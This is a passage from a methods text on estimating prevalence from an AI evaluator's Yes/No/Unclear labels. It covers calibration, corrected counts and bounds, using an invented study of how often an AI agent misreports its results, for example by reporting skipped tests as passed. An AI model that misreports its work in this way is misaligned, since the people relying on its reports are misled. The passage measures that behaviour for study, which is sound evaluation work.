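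The two extra readers are still a good idea. An investigator can get more from them by comparing their labels with the evaluator's text by text and asking each reader for a response set, meaning every label they would accept. If each reader accepts both Yes and No for a transcript that the evaluator labelled Unclear, that is direct evidence that the text is ambiguous. If both give the same firm answer and can point to the evidence for it, the evaluator probably missed that evidence.

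### Predicting how a panel would divide

Extra readers are expensive, so it would help to know which texts need them most. Lail proposes having the evaluator predict the *human label distribution* (the share of a panel that would give each label) and then estimating how far to trust that prediction.

Suppose the evaluator predicts that 70% of experts would answer Yes to a transcript and 30% would answer No. Lail represents this belief with a *Dirichlet distribution*, which assigns a probability to every possible split of the panel. The distribution's parameters work like counts of labels, so the model must set a trust weight, λ, which is the number of labels the prediction counts as. If λ is 5, the belief starts with 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 labels for Yes and 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 for No.

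Each real label then adds 1 to the count for its answer. If three experts read the transcript and all answer No, the counts become 3.5 for Yes and 4.5 for No, and the estimated share of Yes falls from 70% to 44%. If λ were 50, the counts would be 35 and 18, and the estimate would fall only to 66%.

The trust weight can differ from text to text. Lail calculates it as:

log λ = b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + …

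The z values are features of the item, such as the evaluator's stated confidence, how much its prediction changes when someone rewords the prompt, and how closely the text resembles others that experts have labelled. Fitting the model sets the b values to make the experts' existing labels as probable as possible. If experts usually split as the evaluator predicted on texts with a certain feature, that feature raises the trust weight. Fitting does not change the evaluator's predictions.

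The belief then yields separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, through the same split of total entropy that researchers use when they poll several models. Two transcripts with a trust weight of 5 and a predicted even split show what this adds:

| Expert labels so far | Estimated share of Yes | Total entropy | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
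| 5 Yes, 5 No | 50% | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Both transcripts have the same total entropy, so it gives no reason to send one to an expert before the other. The epistemic part of that entropy is larger for the transcript that nobody has read, so another label would improve the estimate more there.

### The dice test

On the 500 dice, whose true probabilities Lail knew, each estimate measured roughly what it should. The aleatoric estimate had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the dice's true randomness and −0.12 with the error in the predicted probabilities. (A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the items in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.) The epistemic estimate had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the error and 0.08 with the randomness.

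The evaluator, GPT-5.6 Terra, made slightly larger errors when it stated higher confidence, with a correlation of 0.22 across all the dice. As described earlier, it stated very high confidence when it had no information about a die. When the description gave strong information, its predictions were almost perfect, but its average confidence was only 14.8 out of 100.

The test was easier than a real evaluation because the statistical model received a feature that recorded how informative each die's description was, and used it to set the trust weights. An investigator with 1,000 transcripts has no such feature and must rely on indirect signs, such as similarity to texts that experts have already labelled. The gain from separating the two parts of the entropy was also moderate, since total entropy had a correlation of 0.57 with the error.

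Lail also tried showing the rolls to the language model and letting it revise its prediction. The average error was 0.258, compared with 0.262 for the formula with the extra feature and 0.307 for the formula without it. Lail describes the formula as the better method, but these figures suggest that the model could update its predictions about as well without the formula.

### The ChaosNLI test

A more realistic test used ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, each with 100 human labels (implication, contradiction or neither). Lail used half of each pair's labels to fit the model and supply additional labels, and the other half to measure the error.

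The error is the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and actual shares of the three labels. It ranges from 0 for a perfect estimate to 2 for a completely wrong one. The evaluator's predictions had an average error of 0.458, while its stated confidence averaged 90.3. Two groups of 50 readers differed by 0.158 on average, so no method could be expected to reach 0.

Each pair started with between 0 and 10 human labels. Several rules then competed to choose the 311 pairs, a tenth of the total, for which additional labels would remove the most error:

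| Rule for choosing pairs | Total error removed |
|---|---|
| Largest epistemic part | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Largest estimated gain from one more label | 12.7 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Highest entropy of the evaluator's prediction | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Choosing by entropy did no better than choosing at random. Sending out the pairs with the fewest labels did about as well as choosing by the epistemic part, and it requires no statistical model. The top two rules differed by 0.7, a small difference given its uncertainty interval of −6.3 to 7.1.

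The trust weights were all close to five labels, so pairs with fewer human labels usually had a larger epistemic part. The two rules therefore chose many of the same pairs and did about equally well. The test supports the unsurprising idea that a new label is more useful for a pair that has few labels already.

The result for the epistemic part was also exploratory. Lail's planned comparison of entropy with the estimated gain from one more label was inconclusive, with an advantage of 4.5 (interval −2.2 to 9.4). The amounts are also small, since 15.0 units over 311 pairs is about 0.05 per pair.

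The method would at first be of little help in choosing among the 200 Unclear transcripts in the invented study. Nobody has labelled any of them, so it can't pick out those with the fewest labels, and any useful ranking would depend on the trust weights, which ChaosNLI couldn't be used to test. In Lail's simulations, the epistemic part had no advantage over entropy when all items had the same trust weight and number of labels. Until there is better evidence, a random sample of the Unclear transcripts is a sensible place to start.

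### Whose disagreement counts

All of these methods use the panel as the standard, so the investigator has to decide who belongs on it. Guerdan and colleagues mention a system's users in one region, a demographic group and licensed specialists as possible populations. Adding readers from the wrong population makes the estimate of that population's judgments more precise, but doesn't show how the intended population would judge the text.

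Suppose that 20% of programmers and 70% of customers would say that the agent in the skipped-tests transcript misreported its results. A panel with equal numbers of each would give 45% Yes, and a panel with nine programmers for every customer would give 25%, but neither figure describes either group. Customers are the natural panel for studying whether agents mislead the people who rely on them, and programmers for studying whether agents break the reporting conventions of software teams. Investigators interested in both questions should report the groups separately.

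The threshold for counting a text as a Yes matters as much as who is on the panel. With a threshold of 50%, a group that makes up a tenth of the panel can't produce a Yes by itself, even if all its members agree. A threshold of 10% would let it do so, but would also count some texts as Yes because a few readers were careless. Guerdan and colleagues treat the threshold as a policy decision. Investigators should choose it before seeing the labels, because otherwise they can easily pick the one that gives a convenient prevalence.

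Experts may notice evidence that other people miss, which helps to identify model uncertainty, but they may also share a professional habit that makes one reading seem like the only possible one. Experienced programmers are clearly the better readers for the step-431 transcript, where the answer depends on matching a test run to a version of the code. For the skipped tests, their agreement could hide an ambiguity that affects everyone else.

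### How many readers an item needs

The datasets that Guerdan and colleagues used had between 3 and 100 human ratings per item. In their simulations, one to three ratings per item were too few to show how people's answers divide, and led to poor choices of evaluator whichever measure of agreement they used. One rating per item on a question with a properly defined "Maybe" option was as useful as three on a question without it.

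For a single text, the number depends on how small a minority the investigator wants to detect. The table shows the chance that a panel of randomly chosen readers will disagree at all:

| Readers | Population divides 50/50 | Population divides 80/20 | Population divides 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 32% | 18% |
| 3 | 75% | 48% | 27% |
| 5 | 94% | 67% | 41% |
| 10 | more than 99% | 89% | 65% |
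| 20 | more than 99% | 99% | 88% |

If readers in general would split 80/20 on a label, a panel of three will often agree unanimously and miss the split, but a panel of five will usually include some disagreement. Estimating the size of the split accurately takes many more readers. If ten readers divide evenly, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 30 percentage points, and with 100 readers it is still about 10.

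Larger panels are also more likely to produce a label given by mistake. If each reader has a 5% chance of mislabelling a clear transcript, a panel of 20 will produce at least one wrong label 64% of the time. One dissenting label in a large panel is therefore weak evidence of ambiguity unless the reader who gave it can defend it.

An investigator who needs only the average rate of disagreement across a collection can use two readers per transcript. Two labels provide little information about any one transcript, but the share of transcripts on which the readers differ is a fair estimate of how often two such readers would differ overall. For this purpose, if the number of labels is fixed, covering more transcripts is usually better than adding readers to each one.

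Reading time adds up quickly when every text needs its own panel. If a transcript takes five minutes to read, ten readers for each of 1,000 transcripts would need about 830 hours in total, while ten readers for each transcript in a random sample of 100 would need about 83. The investigator could save more time by starting with two readers per transcript and adding others where those two disagree or either one accepts both answers. A random selection of the remaining transcripts should also get more readers, because two people often agree by chance.

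Response sets may not take readers much more effort. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that they could even save effort on Yes/No questions, because readers would not have to choose between two reasonable answers, but they did not measure this in their experiments. In simulations, they also found that rankings of evaluators stayed fairly reliable even when readers gave response sets carelessly. Estimates of prevalence were more sensitive to mistakes. Even frequent mistakes had little effect when they were balanced between the two answers, but mistakes that favoured one answer biased the estimate, and adding more readers with the same tendency would not correct it.

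## Estimating prevalence when some labels are Unclear

An investigator who wants a percentage from the 120 Yes, 680 No and 200 Unclear labels first has to decide what it should measure. Statisticians call the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate its *estimand*. "The share of runs in which the agent misreported its results" isn't yet an estimand if some transcripts are ambiguous, because it doesn't specify how to count them.

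### Choosing the estimand

Suppose careful readers reviewed all 1,000 transcripts and found 70 clear cases of misreporting, 690 clearly honest reports and 240 ambiguous transcripts. For 100 of the ambiguous ones, most readers leaned towards Yes.

| Estimand | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cases among all transcripts | 70 / 1,000 | 7% |
| Clear cases among transcripts with a clear answer | 70 / 760 | 9.2% |
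| Majority reading | (70 + 100) / 1,000 | 17% |
| Separate shares | 70, 690 and 240 out of 1,000 | 7% Yes, 69% No, 24% ambiguous |

All four results are correct. Counting only clear cases suits a claim that the agent's developer might dispute. The majority reading is better for estimating how many reports would mislead a typical user, but it counts a 51 to 49 split the same as a unanimous Yes, and it depends on which readers are chosen. Reporting the shares separately is the best default because anyone can calculate the first two percentages from them.

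An investigator could also count each ambiguous text as a fraction, equal to the share of readers who answer Yes. Some statistical procedures do this implicitly by repeatedly drawing one reader's label for each text and pooling the results. Nakamura and colleagues accept averaging when a text has one right answer and the readers are unsure of it. When several readings are defensible, they object that the average is a new quantity that depends on how much weight each reading gets. That is a good reason to disclose the averaging. But the average is a reasonable choice for an investigator who wants to estimate, for example, the chance that a randomly chosen customer would call a report misleading.

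The estimand also determines what the trusted readers have to record. Estimating separate shares requires readers to give response sets instead of a forced Yes or No.

### Correcting Yes and No labels

The simplest correction is for an evaluator that can answer only Yes or No, applied to texts that each have one true answer. Suppose it answers Yes for 200 of 1,000 transcripts. A calibration set shows that the evaluator answers Yes for 80% of the true Yes transcripts (its *sensitivity*) and No for 90% of the true No transcripts (its *specificity*). If θ is the prevalence, then:

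share of Yes labels = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives:

θ = (share of Yes labels + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1), or 14.3%. Statisticians call this the *adjusted count* or the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper on disease screening.

Lee and colleagues show that the raw share from a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity overestimates any prevalence below 75% and underestimates any above it. They simulated 10,000 studies with such a judge at each of 21 prevalences. The usual 95% confidence interval around the raw share almost never contained the true value, except at a few prevalences, while their interval around the corrected estimate contained it about 95% of the time.

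The correction makes the estimate less precise, because it divides by a number below 1 and adds the uncertainty of the calibration set. If the calibration set is a random 200 of the 1,000 transcripts, about 29 will be true Yes and 171 true No. The 95% margin of error around the 14.3% is then about ±7 percentage points. Using only the readers' share of Yes among those 200, without the evaluator, would give a margin of about ±5 points.

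So using an evaluator and correcting for its errors can give a less precise estimate than using the readers' labels alone. Lee and colleagues work out when this happens. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90% and the evaluator can label an unlimited number of texts, the corrected estimate is more precise only when the prevalence is between 17% and 83%. Many properties that investigators look for have a prevalence below 17%. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better, none of the seven evaluators that Lee and colleagues tested was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to improve on human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

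A method called PPI++ uses both sources. It starts from the readers' share of Yes and adjusts it:

estimate = readers' share of Yes + λ × (evaluator's Yes share in all texts − evaluator's Yes share in the calibration set)

If the calibration set contains unusually many transcripts that the evaluator labels Yes, the bracketed term is negative and lowers the estimate. The method chooses λ to minimize the error, so a poor evaluator gets little weight. In the example, λ is about 0.45 and the margin of error falls to about 4 points.

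PPI++ requires a calibration set from the same collection as the texts under study. Lee and colleagues show that this kind of adjustment is biased when the property is more or less common in the calibration set than in those texts. The adjusted count stays correct as long as the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. PPI++ is therefore the better choice when investigators can have a random sample of their own transcripts read, and the adjusted count is better when they have to use a calibration set from elsewhere.

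In practice, corrected estimates can be very imprecise. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) applied the adjusted count to judges' labels to estimate how often 17 language models endorse authoritarian statements. It resampled both the calibration data and the models' responses, so that its intervals would include uncertainty about the judges. When the models answered questionnaires in their own words, the estimate for EuroLLM 9B was 52.1%, with a 95% interval from 33% to 100%. A response counted as authoritarian only if three judges agreed, which probably lowered the sensitivity and made the denominator of the adjusted count small.

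### Correcting three labels

With Unclear as a third label, the investigator can reverse the equation p = Mπ, which gives the label shares that a collection and an evaluator would produce. Lee and colleagues describe this extension for any number of labels. The readers sort the calibration transcripts into clear Yes, clear No and ambiguous, and the investigator counts how often the evaluator gives each label in each group. Suppose the counts give these rates:

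| True state | Evaluator answers Yes | Evaluator answers No | Evaluator answers Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Yes | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Clear No | 2% | 88% | 10% |
| Ambiguous | 20% | 30% | 50% |

Let y, n and a be the shares of transcripts that are clearly Yes, clearly No and ambiguous. The observed shares of Yes and Unclear labels give two equations:

- 0.80y + 0.02n + 0.20a = 0.12
- 0.15y + 0.10n + 0.50a = 0.20

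The shares add up to 1, so n = 1 − y − a. Substituting this leaves:

- 0.78y + 0.18a = 0.10
- 0.05y + 0.40a = 0.10

The solution is y = 7.3%, a = 24.1% and therefore n = 68.6%. The equation for No labels adds nothing new, because the label shares also add up to 1. Multiplying each share by the evaluator's rates shows where the 1,000 labels came from (some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding):

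| True state | Labelled Yes | Labelled No | Labelled Unclear | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Yes | 58 | 4 | 11 | 73 |
| Clear No | 14 | 604 | 69 | 686 |
| Ambiguous | 48 | 72 | 120 | 241 |
| All | 120 | 680 | 200 | 1,000 |

The evaluator labels 20% of the texts Unclear. About 12 percentage points of that share come from ambiguous texts, and the other 8 come from texts with a clear answer. Half of the ambiguous texts are labeled Yes or No instead. The Unclear share is fairly close to the true ambiguous share of 24.1%, but only because these two errors partly cancel. The Yes share is less accurate. Fewer than half of the 120 Yes labels belong to clear cases of misreporting.

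These figures depend heavily on the calibration, especially on how often the evaluator returns Unclear for a clear No, because most transcripts are clear Nos. If the calibration set has 100 clear Nos and the evaluator labels 10 of them Unclear, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 6% to 17%. With a rate of 6%, the estimated shares would be 31% ambiguous and 6% clear Yes. With a rate of 17%, they would be 10% ambiguous and 11% clear Yes. Investigators should therefore calculate a confidence interval for the corrected shares, for example by resampling both the calibration set and the full collection many times and solving the equations each time.

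The correction also reduced precision in Lee and colleagues' simulation of conference reviews. With 200 calibration papers, it lowered the estimated number of "Weak Accepts" from about 312 to about 265, close to the true 250, but raised the standard error from 2.4 to 11.8 papers. Lee and colleagues suggest merging labels that rarely occur, since each true category needs enough examples of its own.

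The equations can also lack a unique solution. If the evaluator gave each label to ambiguous texts at the same rate as to clear Nos, two rows of the table would be identical and no calculation could separate the two groups.

A simpler method works when the calibration set comes from the study's own transcripts. The investigator draws a random sample from each label, has readers sort the transcripts, and weights the results by how common each label is. If 40% of the sampled Yes transcripts turn out to be ambiguous, along with 11% of the No transcripts and 60% of the Unclear ones, the ambiguous share is:

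0.12 × 40% + 0.68 × 11% + 0.20 × 60% = about 24%

This method requires no inversion. It also lets the investigator choose how many transcripts to read from each label, which isn't possible for true states because nobody knows a transcript's true state before reading it. But these percentages hold only for this collection. In a collection with fewer cases of misreporting, a smaller share of the Yes labels would be right, even if the evaluator's error rates were the same.

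### One calibration for several systems

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that investigators who compare agents can reach a confident conclusion in the wrong direction if they calibrate the evaluator once and apply the same correction to every agent. They may want to do this because it saves a lot of reading.

Suppose two agents each misreport their results in 20% of runs. The evaluator has a sensitivity of 80% for both, but its specificity is 90% for the first agent and only 80% for the second, whose honest reports are harder to follow. The raw Yes shares are 24% and 32%. If the investigator corrects both with the first agent's calibration, the estimates are 20% and 31.4%. The correction widens the false gap from 8 points to 11.4 because it divides the gap by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as *Youden's J*. J is 1 for a perfect evaluator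 and 0 for one that does no better than chance, so a shared calibration widens a false gap most when the evaluator is weak.

Fiedler found a severe case in biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam questions. Judges marked the answers of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the true marks were known. Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 points higher. These are the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge:

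| Method | Gemma minus Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Adjusted count, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Adjusted count, separate calibrations | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Dividing the raw gap of −12.7 points by 0.38 gives almost exactly the −33 points in the table. Calibrating separately for each model removed the confident error, but the adjusted count then had an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but exaggerated its size.

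Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. A clear difference rules out a shared calibration, but the lack of one doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On maths questions, for example, the difference in J was within the margin of error and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

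With three labels, the counts alone can sometimes show that error rates measured on one agent's transcripts don't apply to another's. In the invented study, the evaluator labeled 160 of the second agent's 1,000 transcripts Yes, 800 No and 40 Unclear. At the error rates measured on the first agent's transcripts, it would return Unclear for at least 10% of the transcripts in every state, so no mixture of transcripts could produce an Unclear share of 4%. Solving the equations anyway gives an ambiguous share of about −18%. The evaluator must behave differently on the second agent's transcripts, so they need their own calibration set.

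### Ranges instead of single figures

An investigator without a good calibration set can still report *bounds* on the prevalence, which are the lowest and highest values consistent with the data and the assumptions. Economists call this approach *partial identification*.

Suppose every Yes and No label is correct. Of the 1,000 transcripts, 120 are then Yes, 680 are No, and anywhere from none to all of the 200 labeled Unclear could be Yes, so the prevalence is between 12% and 32%. A study of 100,000 transcripts with the same label shares would give the same range because, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) explains, a larger sample reduces random error but also brings in more texts with missing answers.

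Investigators usually get a single number by dropping the Unclear labels, which assumes that the missing answers resemble the observed ones. Manski considers this assumption rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments. Under his "Law of Decreasing Credibility", conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. The statistician William Cochran and two colleagues suggested worst-case calculations for surveys in the 1950s, but Cochran later dismissed the resulting ranges as too wide to be useful. Manski answers that a wide range is an honest account of what the data show. A range of 12% to 32% still rules out some claims, such as that misreporting happens in half of all runs.

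Real evaluators also make mistakes in their Yes and No labels. Chen and colleagues replace the assumption of perfect labels with *calibrated precision*, a minimum share of each label that is correct. Suppose a calibration set shows that at least 90% of Yes labels and at least 95% of No labels are right:

- At least 0.90 × 120 = 108 transcripts are truly Yes, so the prevalence is at least 10.8%.
- At least 0.95 × 680 = 646 transcripts are truly No, so at most 354 are Yes and the prevalence is at most 35.4%.

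The calculation requires no assumptions about the Unclear transcripts. Chen and colleagues prove that each limit is the tightest possible given only the corresponding assumption.

The investigator has to measure precision for the chosen estimand. If only clear cases count, a Yes label on an ambiguous transcript is wrong. With the error rates in the three-label example, only 48% of the Yes labels belong to clear cases, and using that figure would lower the minimum from 10.8% to 5.8%.

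Chen and colleagues also recommend using a cautious estimate of precision, taken from texts outside the main sample. If readers check 50 Yes labels and find 45 correct, the observed precision is 90%, but the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit is only about 80%. Using 80% gives a minimum prevalence of 9.6%.

Their own example shows how informative such ranges can be. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 labelled 1,000 texts for toxicity, and experts had determined that 65% were toxic. GPT-4 labelled 56.2% of the texts toxic and caught 79.5% of the truly toxic ones. If it catches at least that share of toxic texts, at most 56.2/79.5 = 70.7% of the texts can be toxic. A similar argument from its specificity gives a minimum of 49.7%. Cautious estimates of its accuracy widen the range only slightly, to between 46.8% and 74.4%.

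The range is much wider, from 34.8% to 73.1%, if the investigator has stored only the number of models that voted Yes for each text. This is because a vote from Claude 2, which caught 34.5% of the toxic texts, cannot then be told apart from a vote from GPT-4. For a larger set of 28,194 texts, only the vote counts were available, and the upper limit was 100%. Anyone who uses several evaluators should keep each one's label for every text.

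### Why agreement is not enough

It is tempting to skip the calibration set when several models agree. But Chen and colleagues' proof that labels alone fit any prevalence also covers agreement between models, and it takes one line. For any pattern of answers, such as "all five models say Yes":

share of texts with the pattern = θ × (its share among true Yes texts) + (1 − θ) × (its share among true No texts)

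Suppose the pattern occurs in the same share s of true Yes and true No texts. The right-hand side is then θs + (1 − θ)s, which equals s for any θ. If the same holds for every other pattern, the answers fit any prevalence equally well.

Five models might, for example, all answer Yes when an agent apologises and No otherwise. They would agree perfectly, but if agents apologise as often in honest reports as in false ones, the labels would contain no information about misreporting.

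An older approach, introduced by Dawid and Skene in 1979 for human raters, does get an estimate from agreement. It assumes that the raters' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed, so several raters are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same text. Chen and colleagues reject this assumption for language models because they share training data, benchmarks and training methods. Their theorem covers the worst case, and nobody expects five good models to be as useless as the ones in the example. But measuring how useful they are requires texts with trusted labels.

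### Bounds for ambiguous texts

The range from 12% to 32% treats an Unclear label as a missing answer. Some of those transcripts do have an answer, while some ambiguous ones carry a firm label. Nakamura and colleagues' *ambiguity-aware bounds* depend on whether a text is ambiguous instead of on whether the evaluator called it Unclear. Let A be 1 for an ambiguous text and 0 for a clear one, and let Y be 1 for a Yes label and 0 for a No:

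- lowest prevalence = average of (1 − A) × Y
- highest prevalence = average of (1 − A) × Y + A

Clear texts keep their labels, and ambiguous texts all count as No in the first line and as Yes in the second. With the corrected shares from the three-label example, the range is 7.3% to 31.4%, and its width of 24.1 percentage points equals the share of ambiguous texts.

People need to judge only a random sample of the texts. Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement between models as a first estimate of A, then correct it with the sample. Suppose disagreement marks 150 of 1,000 transcripts as ambiguous. People read a random 200, including 30 of those marked, and find that 48 are ambiguous. The models' count was 18 too low in this fifth of the collection, so the corrected total is 150 + 5 × 18 = 240. The corrected estimate is right on average even if disagreement is a poor guide to ambiguity, but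 it is then less precise.

Readers who mark a clear text as ambiguous only make the range wider than necessary, but missing an ambiguous text can make it too narrow. Nakamura and colleagues therefore advise readers to mark a text as ambiguous whenever they can't rule out a defensible alternative.

They applied the method to a study of which countries present climate change as a security issue at the United Nations. To meet that study's definition, a speech has to use the language of existential threat and indicate that the matter belongs to the Security Council. One speaker called climate change "a grave threat to humankind's survival" but didn't refer to the Council. Nakamura and colleagues reviewed 200 randomly chosen speech segments and classed 24 as ambiguous. Seven models labelled all 4,525 segments.

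The study used these labels in a regression to estimate how much more often some groups of countries, such as the permanent members of the Security Council, use security language when other differences are held fixed. The method calculates the lower bound by giving each ambiguous segment the label that lowers the estimate, and the upper bound by giving it the label that raises the estimate. The resulting range was wide enough for an estimated coefficient to change sign. Two standard analyses, which gave each segment a single label, produced much narrower intervals.

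The result is a useful warning, since only 12% of the reviewed segments were ambiguous, but it is also a worst case. To reach the extremes, a coder would have to read similar phrases one way for some countries and the opposite way for others. A coder who decided that existential language is enough would apply that rule to every country. An investigator can get a more realistic range by writing down the few rules that people would defend and calculating the result under each one. In the invented study, the investigator would calculate prevalence once with skipped tests counted as passed and once without.

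### Sorting the Unclear labels by cause

Knowing why answers are missing can make the range much narrower. Jiang and Ding (2016), in *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification*, show this with a survey of HIV in rural Malawi. The survey researchers had no test result for 29% of living participants in 2004 and 43% in 2008, but they had recorded reasons.

Some people had refused the test or were in hospital, and either could be related to having HIV. Others had moved or were temporarily away, or the survey team had lost their results. Jiang and Ding assumed that, among people of the same sex and region, these reasons had nothing to do with HIV, so that HIV was as common in this group as in the whole population. Let o be the share of people with a positive result, s the share missing for suspicious reasons, and r the share missing for unrelated reasons. Without the distinction, the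 prevalence lies between o and o + s + r. With it, the range is:

o / (1 − r) to (o + s) / (1 − r)

Jiang and Ding also used each person's results from other years, since someone with HIV in 2004 still had it in 2006. The range shrank least for men in the south in 2004, from 4.5–17.2% to 5.4–12.9%, and most for women in the north in 2006, from 4.7–23.7% to 5.8–6.7%, a 95% reduction in width.

The gain depends on the assumption about unrelated reasons, which could be wrong. For example, a person may be temporarily away because of illness. Jiang and Ding therefore first classed every reason as suspicious, then moved them into the unrelated group one at a time to show how much each step narrows the range.

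Investigators can do something similar with Unclear labels. Suppose, as in the three-label example, that a review of the 200 Unclear transcripts finds that 120 are ambiguous and 80 have a clear answer that the evaluator missed. For simplicity, suppose also that all the Yes and No labels are correct.

| What the investigator does with the 80 | Range |
|---|---|
| Treats their answers as unknown | 12.0% to 32.0% |
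| Assumes that misreporting is as common among them as in the whole collection | 13.0% to 26.1% |
| Has a person label them, and 11 turn out to be Yes | 13.1% to 25.1% |

The middle row uses Jiang and Ding's formula, with o = 0.12, s = 0.12 and r = 0.08. The formula's assumption is doubtful for Unclear labels that come from model uncertainty if agents that misreport their results also leave confusing records. It is more plausible for labels lost to a software fault, such as when a reply is in a format the program can't read.

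The bottom row needs no such assumption. The answers to these 80 transcripts are still in the text, so a person or a stronger model can look for them, whereas a survey team can't test someone who has left the district. The remaining range is 12 points wide. It comes entirely from the ambiguous transcripts, so more reading won't narrow it, and only a new rule in the rubric or more evidence about the runs could.

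All this requires a reliable way to sort the Unclear labels. Having people read a random sample of the Unclear transcripts is safer than using the evaluator's own explanations, which are unreliable. In Ling and colleagues' experiment, the models cited insufficient information for nearly all of their needless abstentions.

### What to report

Readers of a study can't judge a prevalence unless they know how the investigator got from labels to a percentage. Fiedler's checklist for reports begins with the estimand and whether the figures are raw or corrected. It also asks for the calibration design, the judge's accuracy on each system, and confidence intervals with an explanation of which uncertainties they include. Nakamura and colleagues would add the codebook, and Jiang and Ding the reasons for missing answers. For Yes/No/Unclear labels, the most important addition is the Unclear rate for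 each system. The invented study could report the following:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Shares of runs that clearly misreport results, clearly don't, or are ambiguous to a careful customer |
| Labels, first agent | 120 Yes, 680 No, 200 Unclear (20%) |
| Labels, second agent | 160 Yes, 800 No, 40 Unclear (4%) |
| Treatment of Unclear | Kept as a separate label and corrected with the evaluator's error rates |
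| Calibration | Number of transcripts, how the investigator drew them, who read them, and the error rates for each agent separately |
| Corrected shares, first agent | 7.3% Yes, 68.6% No, 24.1% ambiguous, each with a confidence interval |
| Range, first agent | 7.3% to 31.4%, depending on how one counts the ambiguous runs |

An investigator with no calibration set can still report a range by counting every Unclear label as No, then as Yes, assuming the existing Yes and No labels are correct. The range is 12% to 32% for the first agent and 16% to 20% for the second. The second range lies entirely inside the first, so the investigator can't tell which agent misreports its results more often, and dropping the Unclear labels would have hidden this overlap.
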